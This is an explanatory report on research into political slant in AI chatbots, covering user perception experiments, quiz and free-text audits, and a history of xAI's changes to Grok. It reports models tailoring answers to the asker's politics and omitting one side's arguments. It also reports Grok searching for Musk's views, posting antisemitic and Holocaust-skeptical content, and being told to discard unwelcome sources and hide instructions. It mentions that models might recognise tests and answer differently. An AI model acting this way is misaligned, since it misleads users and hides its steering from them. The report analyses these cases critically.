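A person who distrusts a source might stop making an effort, dismiss its evidence or argue back. DiGiuseppe and Robison used the transcripts to find out which of these happened. They measured effort by counting the words each respondent wrote. They also had another OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, read two transcripts at a time and pick the one in which the human was more argumentative, then do the same for dismissiveness.

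Each transcript went through about 30 comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the results into scores that can rank all the transcripts even if not every pair was compared. The model gives each transcript a score θ and assumes that the probability of A counting as more argumentative than B is exp(θ_A) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B)), which is 1/2 when the scores are equal.

Respondents who had read the strong warning wrote and argued more than the control group but showed little sign of being more dismissive. If they had tuned out, they would have written less. The pattern fits motivated reasoning, in which people put effort into defending a conclusion that suits their side. However, the scores depend on what one model classifies as argumentative. The analysis also does not prove that arguing caused the resistance, since people who were already unconvinced would argue more anyway.

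A user who argues back at least gives the chatbot a chance to reply, but users may still disengage later. The strong warning also made respondents somewhat less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again and slightly lowered their trust in chatbots generally.

Respondents were not necessarily foolish to discount the chatbot, since it is sensible to be more careful with a source that seems to have an agenda. But Altman's donations have little bearing on whether rent control reduces the supply of housing, and respondents could judge ChatGPT's arguments for themselves. Some of the "misconceptions" are also debatable. The belief that a government in difficulty should cut spending as a household would is partly a matter of values, so respondents who kept it had not necessarily resisted a correction. The experiment also covers only one short conversation with one model, among Americans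 recruited online.

DiGiuseppe and Robison gave ChatGPT the same instructions in every group, so their study still shows that perceived slant can change when the chatbot does not. A rise in complaints after a politician attacks a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that its answers have become worse.

### Real slant that people miss

People can also overlook a slant that is there. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made it liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between public safety, schools, welfare and veterans' services, and could revise their budget after talking to the chatbot. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut schools' share of the budget by 5.7 percentage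 points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised schools' share by 5.0.

Another task covered obscure subjects such as multifamily zoning, which allows buildings with several homes. One Republican was starting to favor the idea until the conservative chatbot brought up traffic, property values and "community cohesion". The participant replied, "You make some great points", and decided against it. The chatbot had mostly reported what opponents of such zoning argue, so there was little to object to in any one sentence. This fits an analysis of the budget conversations, which found that the three versions used similar persuasive techniques but stressed different considerations, with the conservative one emphasizing security and the liberal one fairness and equality.

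Only about 54% of participants who used a slanted chatbot later said it was likely or definitely biased. This may overstate how many noticed the slant, because participants were asked whether the models were biased "in any way", and guessing alone would produce about 50%.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues also found that participants who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. This appears to contradict DiGiuseppe and Robison, who provide much better evidence on whether believing in a bias reduces its influence, because they assigned their warnings at random before the conversation. Fisher, Feng and colleagues didn't randomly assign participants to notice the bias. Only about 100 people noticed it, and they may have had the most blatantly biased conversations.

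A chatbot can shift opinion without being told to take a side. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 for more teaching about ethnic minorities. Readers then gave their views on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

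| Account | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |

All the accounts were factually accurate. The default version moved opinion about half as far from the Wikipedia result as the deliberately liberal one did. A difference of 0.10 on a five-point scale is small, and it was not statistically significant when liberals, moderates and conservatives were analyzed separately. Karell, the study's senior author, said in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the effects are modest but could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts.

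Shu and colleagues measured readers' opinions but not whether readers noticed a slant, so the results can't show how many missed it. The baseline is also open to question, because someone who considers Wikipedia slanted could describe the same difference as GPT-4o correcting that slant or making it worse. The experiment does show that a choice of emphasis can influence readers even when a fact-checker would find nothing to correct.

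### When people can see the slant

Noticing a slant does not always protect people from it. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot to check political headlines. Participants saw examples of the outlets each chatbot used, such as *Mother Jones* or Breitbart, with coloured labels marking each source's leaning. Most of the 705 participants correctly perceived the chatbots' leanings.

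Their trust in the headlines shifted anyway. In the first of two experiments, where everyone used both chatbots, trust in a true headline rose by 0.93 on a five-point scale when the chatbot called it true, and trust in a false headline fell by 0.78 when the chatbot called it false. Wrong verdicts also shifted trust, which fell by 0.96 when the chatbot called a true headline false. The chatbots helped on balance because they were right about most headlines.

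The chatbot's politics mattered mainly for true headlines that favored the other side. For instance, a conservative's trust in a true headline that was good for Democrats rose less when they saw the chatbot as far from their own politics than when they saw it as fairly moderate. There was no such pattern for false headlines. When participants chose a chatbot in the second experiment, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. People may therefore care more about a chatbot's politics when choosing it than when deciding whether to believe it.

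Differences between the studies may explain why these results seem to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's. People have usually only just come across a headline, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's respondents were defending beliefs they had already declared. The chatbots in He, Horne and Nevo's study also cited sources and, where possible, an established fact-checking site. People seem more willing to believe a source they dislike about a checkable claim than to let it talk them out of an opinion.

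### What a complaint is evidence of

How much a complaint reveals about an answer depends on how often people would make the same complaint if the answer were balanced. By Bayes' rule, a complaint multiplies the odds that an answer is slanted by this ratio:

P(complaint | slanted) / P(complaint | balanced)

Suppose 54% of readers call a slanted answer biased, as in Fisher, Feng and colleagues' experiment, and 40% say the same of a balanced one, an invented figure. A complaint is then 1.35 times as likely when the answer is slanted, which raises an even chance of slant to only about 57%. On a subject like the Beirut massacre, where committed partisans may object to almost any account, the ratio would be close to 1 and a complaint would be almost no evidence of slant.

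A complaint is stronger evidence of bias when it comes from someone whose side the answer supposedly favours, as with the Democrats who saw a left-wing slant in chatbots.

Complaints from both sides do not prove that an answer is balanced, although people accused of bias often take comfort in them. In the earlier notation, if the real slant s is −1 and a and b are both 2, Republicans report −3 and Democrats report +1. Each party sees a slant towards the other, even though the answer leans left.

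A complaint may reflect a reader's strong commitment, a warning they have heard, or their firm idea of what a fair answer would contain. It may also be insincere. Vallone and colleagues point out that partisans sometimes protest because they hope for more favourable treatment, and that satisfied partisans rarely write in.

Developers should still consider the content of a complaint. If a user says an answer on voter ID left out the best argument for requiring it, anyone can check whether it did, whatever the user's politics.

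A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that an answer is fair. A Republican who feels insulted by an answer may report it, but the one who changed their mind about zoning had no reason to. If a developer fixed only the answers that drew complaints, this kind of slanted emphasis could remain, because readers can't easily object to the omission of arguments they never see.

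## Independent tests of political slant in chatbot answers

Output tests score a chatbot's answers by a fixed rule instead of asking readers to rate them. The results depend on which questions the researchers ask, whether the model must pick from a list or can write freely, what else is in the prompt, and what counts as left or right.

### Questionnaires with fixed options

The first tests used quizzes written for people. The best-known quiz, the Political Compass Test, has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The website converts the answers into a position on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

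For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado gave 11 such quizzes to 24 chatbots, ten times each, in December 2023 and January 2024. Each prompt contained a question, the allowed answers and a request to choose one. GPT-3.5 matched each reply to an option, and if the chatbot had declined to choose, Rozado asked again, up to ten times. On the Political Compass, where scores run from −10 to 10, the chatbots averaged −3.7 on the economic axis (left) and −4.2 on the social axis (libertarian). Most of the other quizzes also put them left of centre. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classified most of the chatbots as centrist, so the centre evidently differs between quizzes.

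Researchers soon criticized tests that ask chatbots to choose an option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of 12 earlier studies using the Political Compass had forced models to pick one. When they showed ten models the four options without insisting on a choice, both versions of GPT-4 never picked one, and even the model that chose most often gave no choice about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 replies that picked no option, 63% argued both sides and only 6% were refusals. If a chatbot normally argues both sides, a test that forces it to pick one measures behavior that its users rarely see.

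Small changes in wording also affected the scores. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" each proposition and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to "state" its opinion, a bigger gap than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart in 2020. On 23 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another.

Still, both models in this experiment stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording. The criticism therefore weakens claims about how far left a model is, or which of two models is further left, more than it weakens the claim that they lean left at all. Rozado also reported that dropping the request to choose an option barely changed his results, although more replies became unusable. He could still score so many replies probably because he had a model interpret the long ones, while Röttger and colleagues counted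 only replies that named a single option.

### Scoring free text

In a later report, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) conceded that forced choices don't resemble ordinary use and added three measures based on free text. He had models write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures. He then compared their phrasing with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, and had GPT-4o mini label the politics of the recommendations and the tone of the comments. The chatbots leaned left on all three measures. Rozado notes that the phrasing comparison has a weakness, because phrases that Democrats favour, such as "domestic violence", may simply be more common in everyday English than phrases that Republicans favour, such as "balanced budget".

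Free-text answers need a grader, and graders may misplace the political centre, as quizzes do. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios, such as a union dispute at work, with growing pressure to take a stand. Three other models graded the replies from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven of the eight models averaged between 25 and 39, and Grok averaged −8, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the graders also gave an average of 15.5 to a control answer meant to be balanced. If 15.5 is their real centre, the seven models were only 9 to 23 points to the left of it, and Grok was 23 points to the right. One control answer is not enough to recalibrate the scale, but it shows how much the grader can affect the results.

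Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 43 models vote on 1,221 bills as if they were members of Congress, and also gave them Supreme Court cases and voter-survey questions. Many models looked moderate overall only because strongly liberal positions on some topics offset strongly conservative ones on others, so someone who asks about a single topic may get a more partisan answer than the overall score suggests. However, Aldahoul and colleagues detected no persuasive effect when voters discussed policy with models that had no instructions to argue for a side.

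### Changing who asks

Most of these tests assume a model gives much the same answers to anyone. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested this assumption by keeping the questions the same and changing the information the model had about the person asking. In April 2026 they collected 30,990 responses from six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

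They began with no information about the asker and used three instruments: the Political Compass, 25 questions from Pew Research Center's Political Typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of the American public. The survey questions have an advantage over quizzes. Pew had recorded how Democrats and Republicans answered them, so nobody had to decide which option was "left". Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far each model's answers were from those of each party's supporters. For a question with K options in order, this distance (the normalised Wasserstein distance) is

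d = (|M₁ − P₁| + … + |Mₖ₋₁ − Pₖ₋₁|) / (K − 1), with k = K

where Mⱼ is the share of the model's answers that fall in the first j options and Pⱼ is the same share for the party's supporters. In an invented example, a question asks whether the government should spend more, the same or less on something. Democrats divide 60%, 30% and 10%, Republicans divide 10%, 30% and 60%, and the model answers "more". Its distance from Democrats is (0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.25 and its distance from Republicans is (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75, so the answer counts as closer to Democrats.

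All six models leaned left on all three instruments. On the full set of survey questions, the lean was modest, with the models' answers closer to Democrats' on 57% to 63% of them. The quiz's design is unlikely to explain the Political Compass result. Agreeing with a proposition is the right-wing answer in 36 cases and the left-wing answer in only 20, so a model that tended to agree with everything would score further to the right.

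Törnberg and Schimmel then took the 500 survey questions on which the parties differed most and added one sentence before each. The ranges in the table cover the six models.

| What the model reads before the question | Share of answers closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| The asker is a university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the default |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view" | 85–93% |
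| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" | 14–43% |

The conservative sentence lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and put all six models closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass, every model except GPT-4o moved into the right-wing half.

The progressive sentence moved answers about an eighth as far as the conservative one did (0.010 against 0.081). The difference is smaller when measured by share of questions, at 10 to 17 points against 28 to 62. The exact ratio means little, because the shift towards Democrats averaged roughly zero when Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the questions. Models that already answer like Democrats have little room to move further in that direction.

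### An inferred auditor or a real lean?

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models treat a bare multiple-choice question as coming from a researcher who expects a liberal answer, and that part of the measured lean is sycophancy towards this imagined researcher. To test this, they asked the models which option the asker wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. When the models had no information about the asker, 75% of their answers named the option that Democrats favour, compared with 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one. When the models had to describe the unknown asker, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and most of them cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.

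A simpler reading is that the default lean is real and that most users encounter it, since people seldom state their party before asking a political question. One of Törnberg and Schimmel's own follow-ups supports this reading. They introduced the asker as an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing civics homework or a retiree who had received a survey in the mail. None of these introductions changed the average distance from Democrats by more than 0.035, while introducing the asker as a conservative Republican changed it by 0.47 on the same questions. If the liberal answers were tailored to an academic, they should have become less liberal when the asker was a retiree. The models also rated the unknown asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), which is close to the midpoint. And a model that has to guess which answer someone wants may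 name the answer it would have given anyway.

The follow-up can't show how the models would answer a retiree in an ordinary chat, because all three introductions kept the multiple-choice format and two of them mentioned a survey.

Törnberg and Schimmel also note that the models furthest left by default moved furthest right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80), which they take as a sign that the models were accommodating the asker. But if the conservative sentence moves every model to roughly the same position, those that started further left have to move further, whether they are pleasing a conservative or treating the sentence as an instruction to answer like one.

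The two readings overlap more than the paper's title suggests. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the default lean is real but argue that it depends on context. The default result probably applies to a user who reveals nothing about their politics, but it is a poor guide to how a chatbot will answer when its memory of earlier conversations shows that the user votes Republican.

Sycophancy can also shift answers to the left when they have room to move that way. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Fu, Meng and colleagues had 13 models comment on invented news items with evidence for both sides. When the prompt described the user as a particular kind of liberal or conservative, all 13 shifted towards that side. The largest shifts were 9 points to the right and 7 to the left on a scale from −10 to 10. The descriptions were a paragraph long, so they were a stronger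 cue than a passing remark.

A user might not notice such a shift. Graders found that the answers left out one side's facts or arguments 9% of the time by default, 20% when the model's only information about the user was their political type, and 28% when the user had argued for a position.

### Balance in 30 words

In its June 2026 test, the *Washington Post* asked six models Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's questions. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, the models had to answer in 30 words with personalisation turned off. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the model versions.

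| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Gab, a right-wing social network, makes Arya and advertises the model's "conservative principles", so Arya's result suggests that a maker's intentions are not enough to remove a left lean.

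With 30 questions, each answer accounts for about three percentage points. GPT-5.5 gave 24 answers with only left-leaning arguments and one with only right-leaning arguments, a difference too large for a few doubtful labels to explain. For Grok the figures were 12 and 10, so the finding that even Grok leans left depends on a difference of two answers. Nearly three quarters of Grok's answers gave only one side, though Mediaite ranks it among the most balanced models.

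Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots, reached a different conclusion about Grok a month earlier, after putting more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Because that figure combines three faults, it doesn't measure slant. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left and those from Grok mostly leaned right. Different questions or a different version of Grok could explain the disagreement. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had changed noticeably in response to the shift in Washington's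 politics.

The word limit in the *Post*'s test also drew criticism. Thirty words are enough for a sentence or two, so a model that would normally write a paragraph for each side has to leave something out. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a LessWrong forum post, describes rerunning the test on two of the models and removing the test's constraints one after another. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

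| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80% | 43% |
| Word limit removed | 62% | 17% |
| All the *Post*'s instructions removed | 34% | 9% |
| "Fringe" questions also removed | 16% | 0% |

For GPT-5.5, removing the word limit lowered the share by 18 points, and removing the other instructions lowered it by another 28. Those instructions included using ninth-grade language, avoiding the first person, and not giving "the essay" a title. The post's author suspects that the word "essay" encouraged the model to argue for one side, though the effect was within the margin of error.

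The last step removed questions on which fewer than 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. One of these was whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Most Republicans don't want that, so an answer that gives only arguments against conquest is hardly biased against them. Keeping such questions can also reward odd answers. The Decoder notes that only Gemini's answer included an argument for expansion (that it could strengthen the economy), and the *Post*'s scoring counted that as balance.

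The rerun shows that the 80% figure doesn't describe GPT-5.5's ordinary answers. But a short limit doesn't force a model to be one-sided, because Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit. Brevity also can't explain why GPT-5.5's one-sided answers leaned left. If the model had only lacked space, it should have dropped the left-leaning argument about as often as the right-leaning one, but it almost never dropped the left-leaning one. Fringe questions account for some of this imbalance, but probably not all of it.

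An answer can also present both sides and still favour one. In the rerun, two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, graded the overall leaning of the answers that remained after the last step. They rated 67% of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of centre, but only about one in ten solidly left. They rated 81% of Claude's answers even-handed and 16% centre-left. GPT-5.5 therefore still leaned left under the rerun's fairest conditions, but much more mildly than the *Post*'s headline figure suggests.

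### How researchers write the prompts

To test many topics under the same conditions, researchers often use templates such as "Write an essay about X" and replace X with a phrase that names a topic and sometimes takes a position on it. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared 2,700 templated prompts with 2,700 that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote to imitate real users' messages. Both sets covered the same six topics, including immigration, climate change and the war in Ukraine, and the same three kinds of request: help with writing, information, and the model's opinion.

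The two sets gave systematically different estimates of the same model's leaning. The gap was clearest when the user was supposed to be neutral, because the templates made the model look more slanted in whichever direction the inserted phrase pointed. For example, a phrase about the severity of climate change already favours one side, so a model that answers in line with it can appear slanted when the slant came from the researcher.

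Templates may also reveal that a test is taking place. Chalkidis had three people and three models rank prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them. Both groups put the templates last, but the models distinguished them more sharply and agreed with one another more. A model that recognises a test might answer it differently, which would fit Törnberg and Schimmel's idea of an inferred auditor. But the models only ranked the prompts, so the exercise doesn't show that recognising a test changes a model's answers.

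### Voting advice outside the United States

American tests usually sort answers between two parties, a method that doesn't transfer easily to countries with many parties. Danish researchers tested several leading chatbots in February and March 2026. They concluded that the chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

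In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) examined how chatbot voting advice can go wrong, using Japan's 2026 Lower House election. They gave five models with web search 36,300 invented voter profiles and asked which of 11 parties each voter should support. The profiles varied by gender, region and type of area, and most included an opinion on one issue, such as nuclear power or defence spending.

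When the profile contained no opinion, the models did not all lean left. Three of the five recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party 41% to 50% of the time, far more often than they recommended the Communists. The other two, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, refused to name a party in more than half of these cases.

Opposing an amendment to the constitution, a left-leaning position, was enough on its own to raise the probability that a model recommended the Japanese Communist Party to a voter by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Two other parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, were equally left-leaning on this issue. The advice therefore matched the voter's opinion but favoured one of several suitable parties, which a test that only separates left from right would miss.

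Miyazaki and Hall attribute the slant to the sources the models could reach. Major Japanese newspapers block AI companies' web crawlers, while the Communist Party's website and newspaper are open to everyone. The party's site was among the most cited, and models often classified its newspaper as independent journalism. If this explanation is right, retraining a model might not remove the slant, because the search results would reintroduce it.

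The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, however, because Miyazaki and Hall did not vary which sites the models could read. The two versions of Grok cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, yet they showed the largest swings to the Communists. The models may also have learned in training to associate opposition to amending the constitution with the Communist Party.

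## Complaints about Grok and the changes xAI made

Elon Musk's company xAI released the chatbot Grok in November 2023 as an alternative to rivals that Musk considered left-leaning. Disputes about Grok leave an unusually full record. Since March 2025 anyone on X, Musk's social network, has been able to tag Grok in a reply and get a public answer. Musk often objects to those answers in public, and since May 2025 xAI has published many of the system prompts behind them. Outsiders can therefore sometimes follow a dispute from the answer to the complaint, the new instruction and the next answer. (xAI became part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026 and now trades under another name.)

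### A "woke" Grok, 2023

Grok became available to X's premium subscribers in December 2023, and users soon found that it gave progressive answers on climate change, social justice and transgender identity. Rozado gave it the Political Compass Test, which placed it slightly further into the left-libertarian quadrant than ChatGPT. Musk promised "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral".

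xAI was not yet publishing its prompts, so outsiders can't tell what it changed. The slight gap between Grok and ChatGPT meant very little, given how far rewording alone can move a score on that quiz, though the left lean itself may well have been real.

### An instruction that protected Musk and Trump, February 2025

When X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation, it named Musk. In February 2025 its answer changed. Users who asked to see Grok's reasoning found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

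xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", according to Fortune (2025). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk had no part in the change. Only xAI could confirm any of this. But even on Babuschkin's account, one employee could alter what Grok told everybody about the company's owner.

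The original answer was also flawed, because "biggest" could mean the most false posts or the most people reached. xAI could have told Grok to explain that ambiguity and compare several people's records. The instruction instead made Grok discard evidence based on what it concluded, and only when two named men would not welcome the conclusion.

xAI also changed the prompt after Grok named Musk or Trump when users asked which living American it would execute. That case is easier to defend. A chatbot has no good reason to nominate anyone for execution, and a rule against doing so can protect everyone equally.

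### "White genocide" and the published prompts, May 2025

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. When one user asked whether a post about a pitcher's pay was accurate, Grok didn't mention baseball. It called the genocide claim "highly debated", though it added that South African courts and officials had rejected it. Czopek found no evidence that South Africa had organised killings of white farmers, so calling the claim "highly debated" was false balance, even though Grok also mentioned that courts and officials had rejected it.

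On May 15 xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The month before, Grok had told users that no trustworthy source backed Musk's claims of white genocide, so many people suspected that someone at xAI wanted a different answer. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show who ordered the change or why.

xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to alter the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* notes that xAI and Anthropic were two of the only major AI companies checked that had made theirs public.

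In the same month, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered around six million Jews, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". Grok later attributed this to a programming error. Historians have documented the figure thoroughly, so the answer was false and needed correcting.

### An answer about political violence, June 2025

In June an X user complained that Grok was too progressive because it had said that violence from right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly". Musk agreed, accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it.

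This claim is about deaths, which researchers can count. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, multiple studies support Grok's answer, though the article doesn't name them. On that evidence, it was a contradicting answer, accurate but unwelcome. In his remark about legacy media, Musk attacked the claim's source and offered no competing count.

When reporters later asked Grok a similar question using its July instructions, it answered that since 2016 the left had been "associated with more violent incidents". One side can carry out more attacks while the other kills more people, so the June and July answers could both be true. The July answer would still need its own evidence.

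Any such count also depends on judgements about which killings were political, which side an attacker with confused views belonged to and when to start counting. A better answer would have given the figures and explained these judgements. That would have met the fair objection that the original answer lacked detail, though it might not have satisfied Musk.

On June 21 Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements that xAI could use in training. Czopek found many falsehoods among the replies, including claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that second-hand smoke isn't real. It is unclear how much of this material xAI used. A developer that collected training data this way would have to check it carefully, because the most eager contributors are likely to be people who feel that mainstream sources have rejected their beliefs.

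### Five changes in ten days, July 2025

Musk announced on July 4 that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". On the evening of Sunday, July 6, xAI added several lines to Grok's published prompt. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* quotes the new lines, including instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated".

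Because of the second condition, the line, taken literally, only stopped Grok from withholding a well-supported claim because it might offend. The line about the media is harder to defend, because it dictated Grok's conclusion about a whole class of sources before Grok had read any of them. Another line instructed Grok not to repeat this to the user.

On July 8, Fortune (2025) reported that users were already complaining of a renewed tilt to the right. Grok had told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and had cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Within about a month, Grok had drawn complaints of both left-wing and right-wing slant.

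Later that day, Grok replied to a troll account that had a Jewish surname and had mocked children killed in the Texas floods. Grok said people with such surnames "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism". When asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler, and it also called itself "MechaHitler". That evening, Grok's account said xAI was removing the posts, and Grok temporarily stopped giving written replies. A Turkish court and the Polish government also took action after Grok insulted politicians from their countries the same week.

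Few people would object to these deletions. They did mean, however, that the public record of the episode now consists largely of screenshots.

Three explanations followed. Grok's replies attributed the behaviour to "an earlier model iteration". Musk said on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On July 12 xAI apologised and said that an update to code separate from the language model had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok to be "maximally based" (internet slang for being unashamed of one's opinions), not to fear offending politically correct people, and to match the tone of the X posts it was answering.

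Musk's explanation is consistent with xAI's, since an instruction to match the tone of extremist posts would make a chatbot very compliant. But outsiders couldn't verify xAI's account from the published prompts. The programmer Willison pointed out that the sentence about offending politically correct people appeared nowhere in the prompts' public history. xAI updated that archive by hand, and Willison argued that it should update automatically.

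Many people instead blamed the line added on July 6. xAI removed that line but restored it a week later, so the company evidently didn't consider it the main cause. The table shows the changes in order.

| Date in July 2025 | Change to Grok's instructions |
|---|---|
| July 6 | Assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and don't avoid substantiated "politically incorrect" claims |
| After the posts of July 8 | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line |
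| July 11 | Be more independent and don't "blindly trust" secondary sources such as mainstream media |
| By July 15 | Don't adopt the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok |
| July 15 | xAI restores the "politically incorrect" line |

### Looking up the owner's opinion

xAI added the instruction about Musk's beliefs in response to a different complaint. It released Grok 4 on July 9, and users noticed that the model often searched for Musk's views before answering political questions. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed this with the question "Should we colonize Mars?"

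xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, was that a user who asks "What do you think?" presents the model with a puzzle. The model reasons that an AI has no opinions. It also knows that xAI made it, so it looks for what xAI or Musk has said in order to "align itself with the company". The new instruction said that answers "must stem from your independent analysis". xAI added a comment to the prompt saying that following Musk was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder (2025).

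If xAI's account is right, nobody had told Grok to agree with Musk, and the model inferred whose opinion to follow. Törnberg and Schimmel similarly suspect that models tailor their answers to an imagined researcher. Someone checking the published prompt for favouritism would have found none. Users noticed Grok's deference to Musk only because Grok 4 displayed its reasoning and searches.

### The New York Times analysis

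To find out whether Grok's answers had shifted overall, the *New York Times* used its programming interface to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The reporters supplied the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates, which let them recreate earlier versions of the chatbot and ask each one the same questions. They analysed thousands of answers.

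By July 11, 2025, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. FlowingData quotes both findings. The Decoder says only that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, which describes where its answers stood, not which way they had moved. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* agrees with FlowingData that answers on these topics moved left.

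The totals alone are weak evidence of a general push to the right. With 41 questions, "more than half" means at least 21, and "about a third" is about 14. If a coin toss had decided whether each of 35 answers moved left or right, a split of 21 to 14 or wider would occur about 31% of the time. The pattern by subject is more informative, because random changes would probably not have moved economic answers one way and social answers the other.

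Some of the clearest evidence comes from particular answers before and after a change. WBUR (2025) describes the last case in this table.

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | Can't say "without neutral statistics" (May 16 prompt) | The left, by number of incidents (July 6 prompt) |
| How many genders are there? | "Potentially infinite" (July 8) | Two, and the earlier idea is "subjective fluff" (July 11) |
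| What is the greatest threat to Western civilization? | "Misinformation and disinformation" | "Low fertility rates" |

Musk, xAI's owner, had objected to the answer about Western civilization and said he would "fix that by morning". xAI replaced one contestable opinion with another, which matched a concern he often raises.

The *Times* also tested a version that xAI sold to businesses without these editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the slant of the public Grok came from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison is good evidence that the instructions caused much of the difference, and Musk's public promises show what he wanted. But a third of the answers moved the other way, which suggests that xAI could not steer Grok precisely. The evidence is too weak to support the stronger claim in eWeek's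 *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) that the answers shifted with whatever frustrated Musk on X that day, because the tests recreated only a handful of dates and nobody has counted the complaints from Musk that changed nothing.

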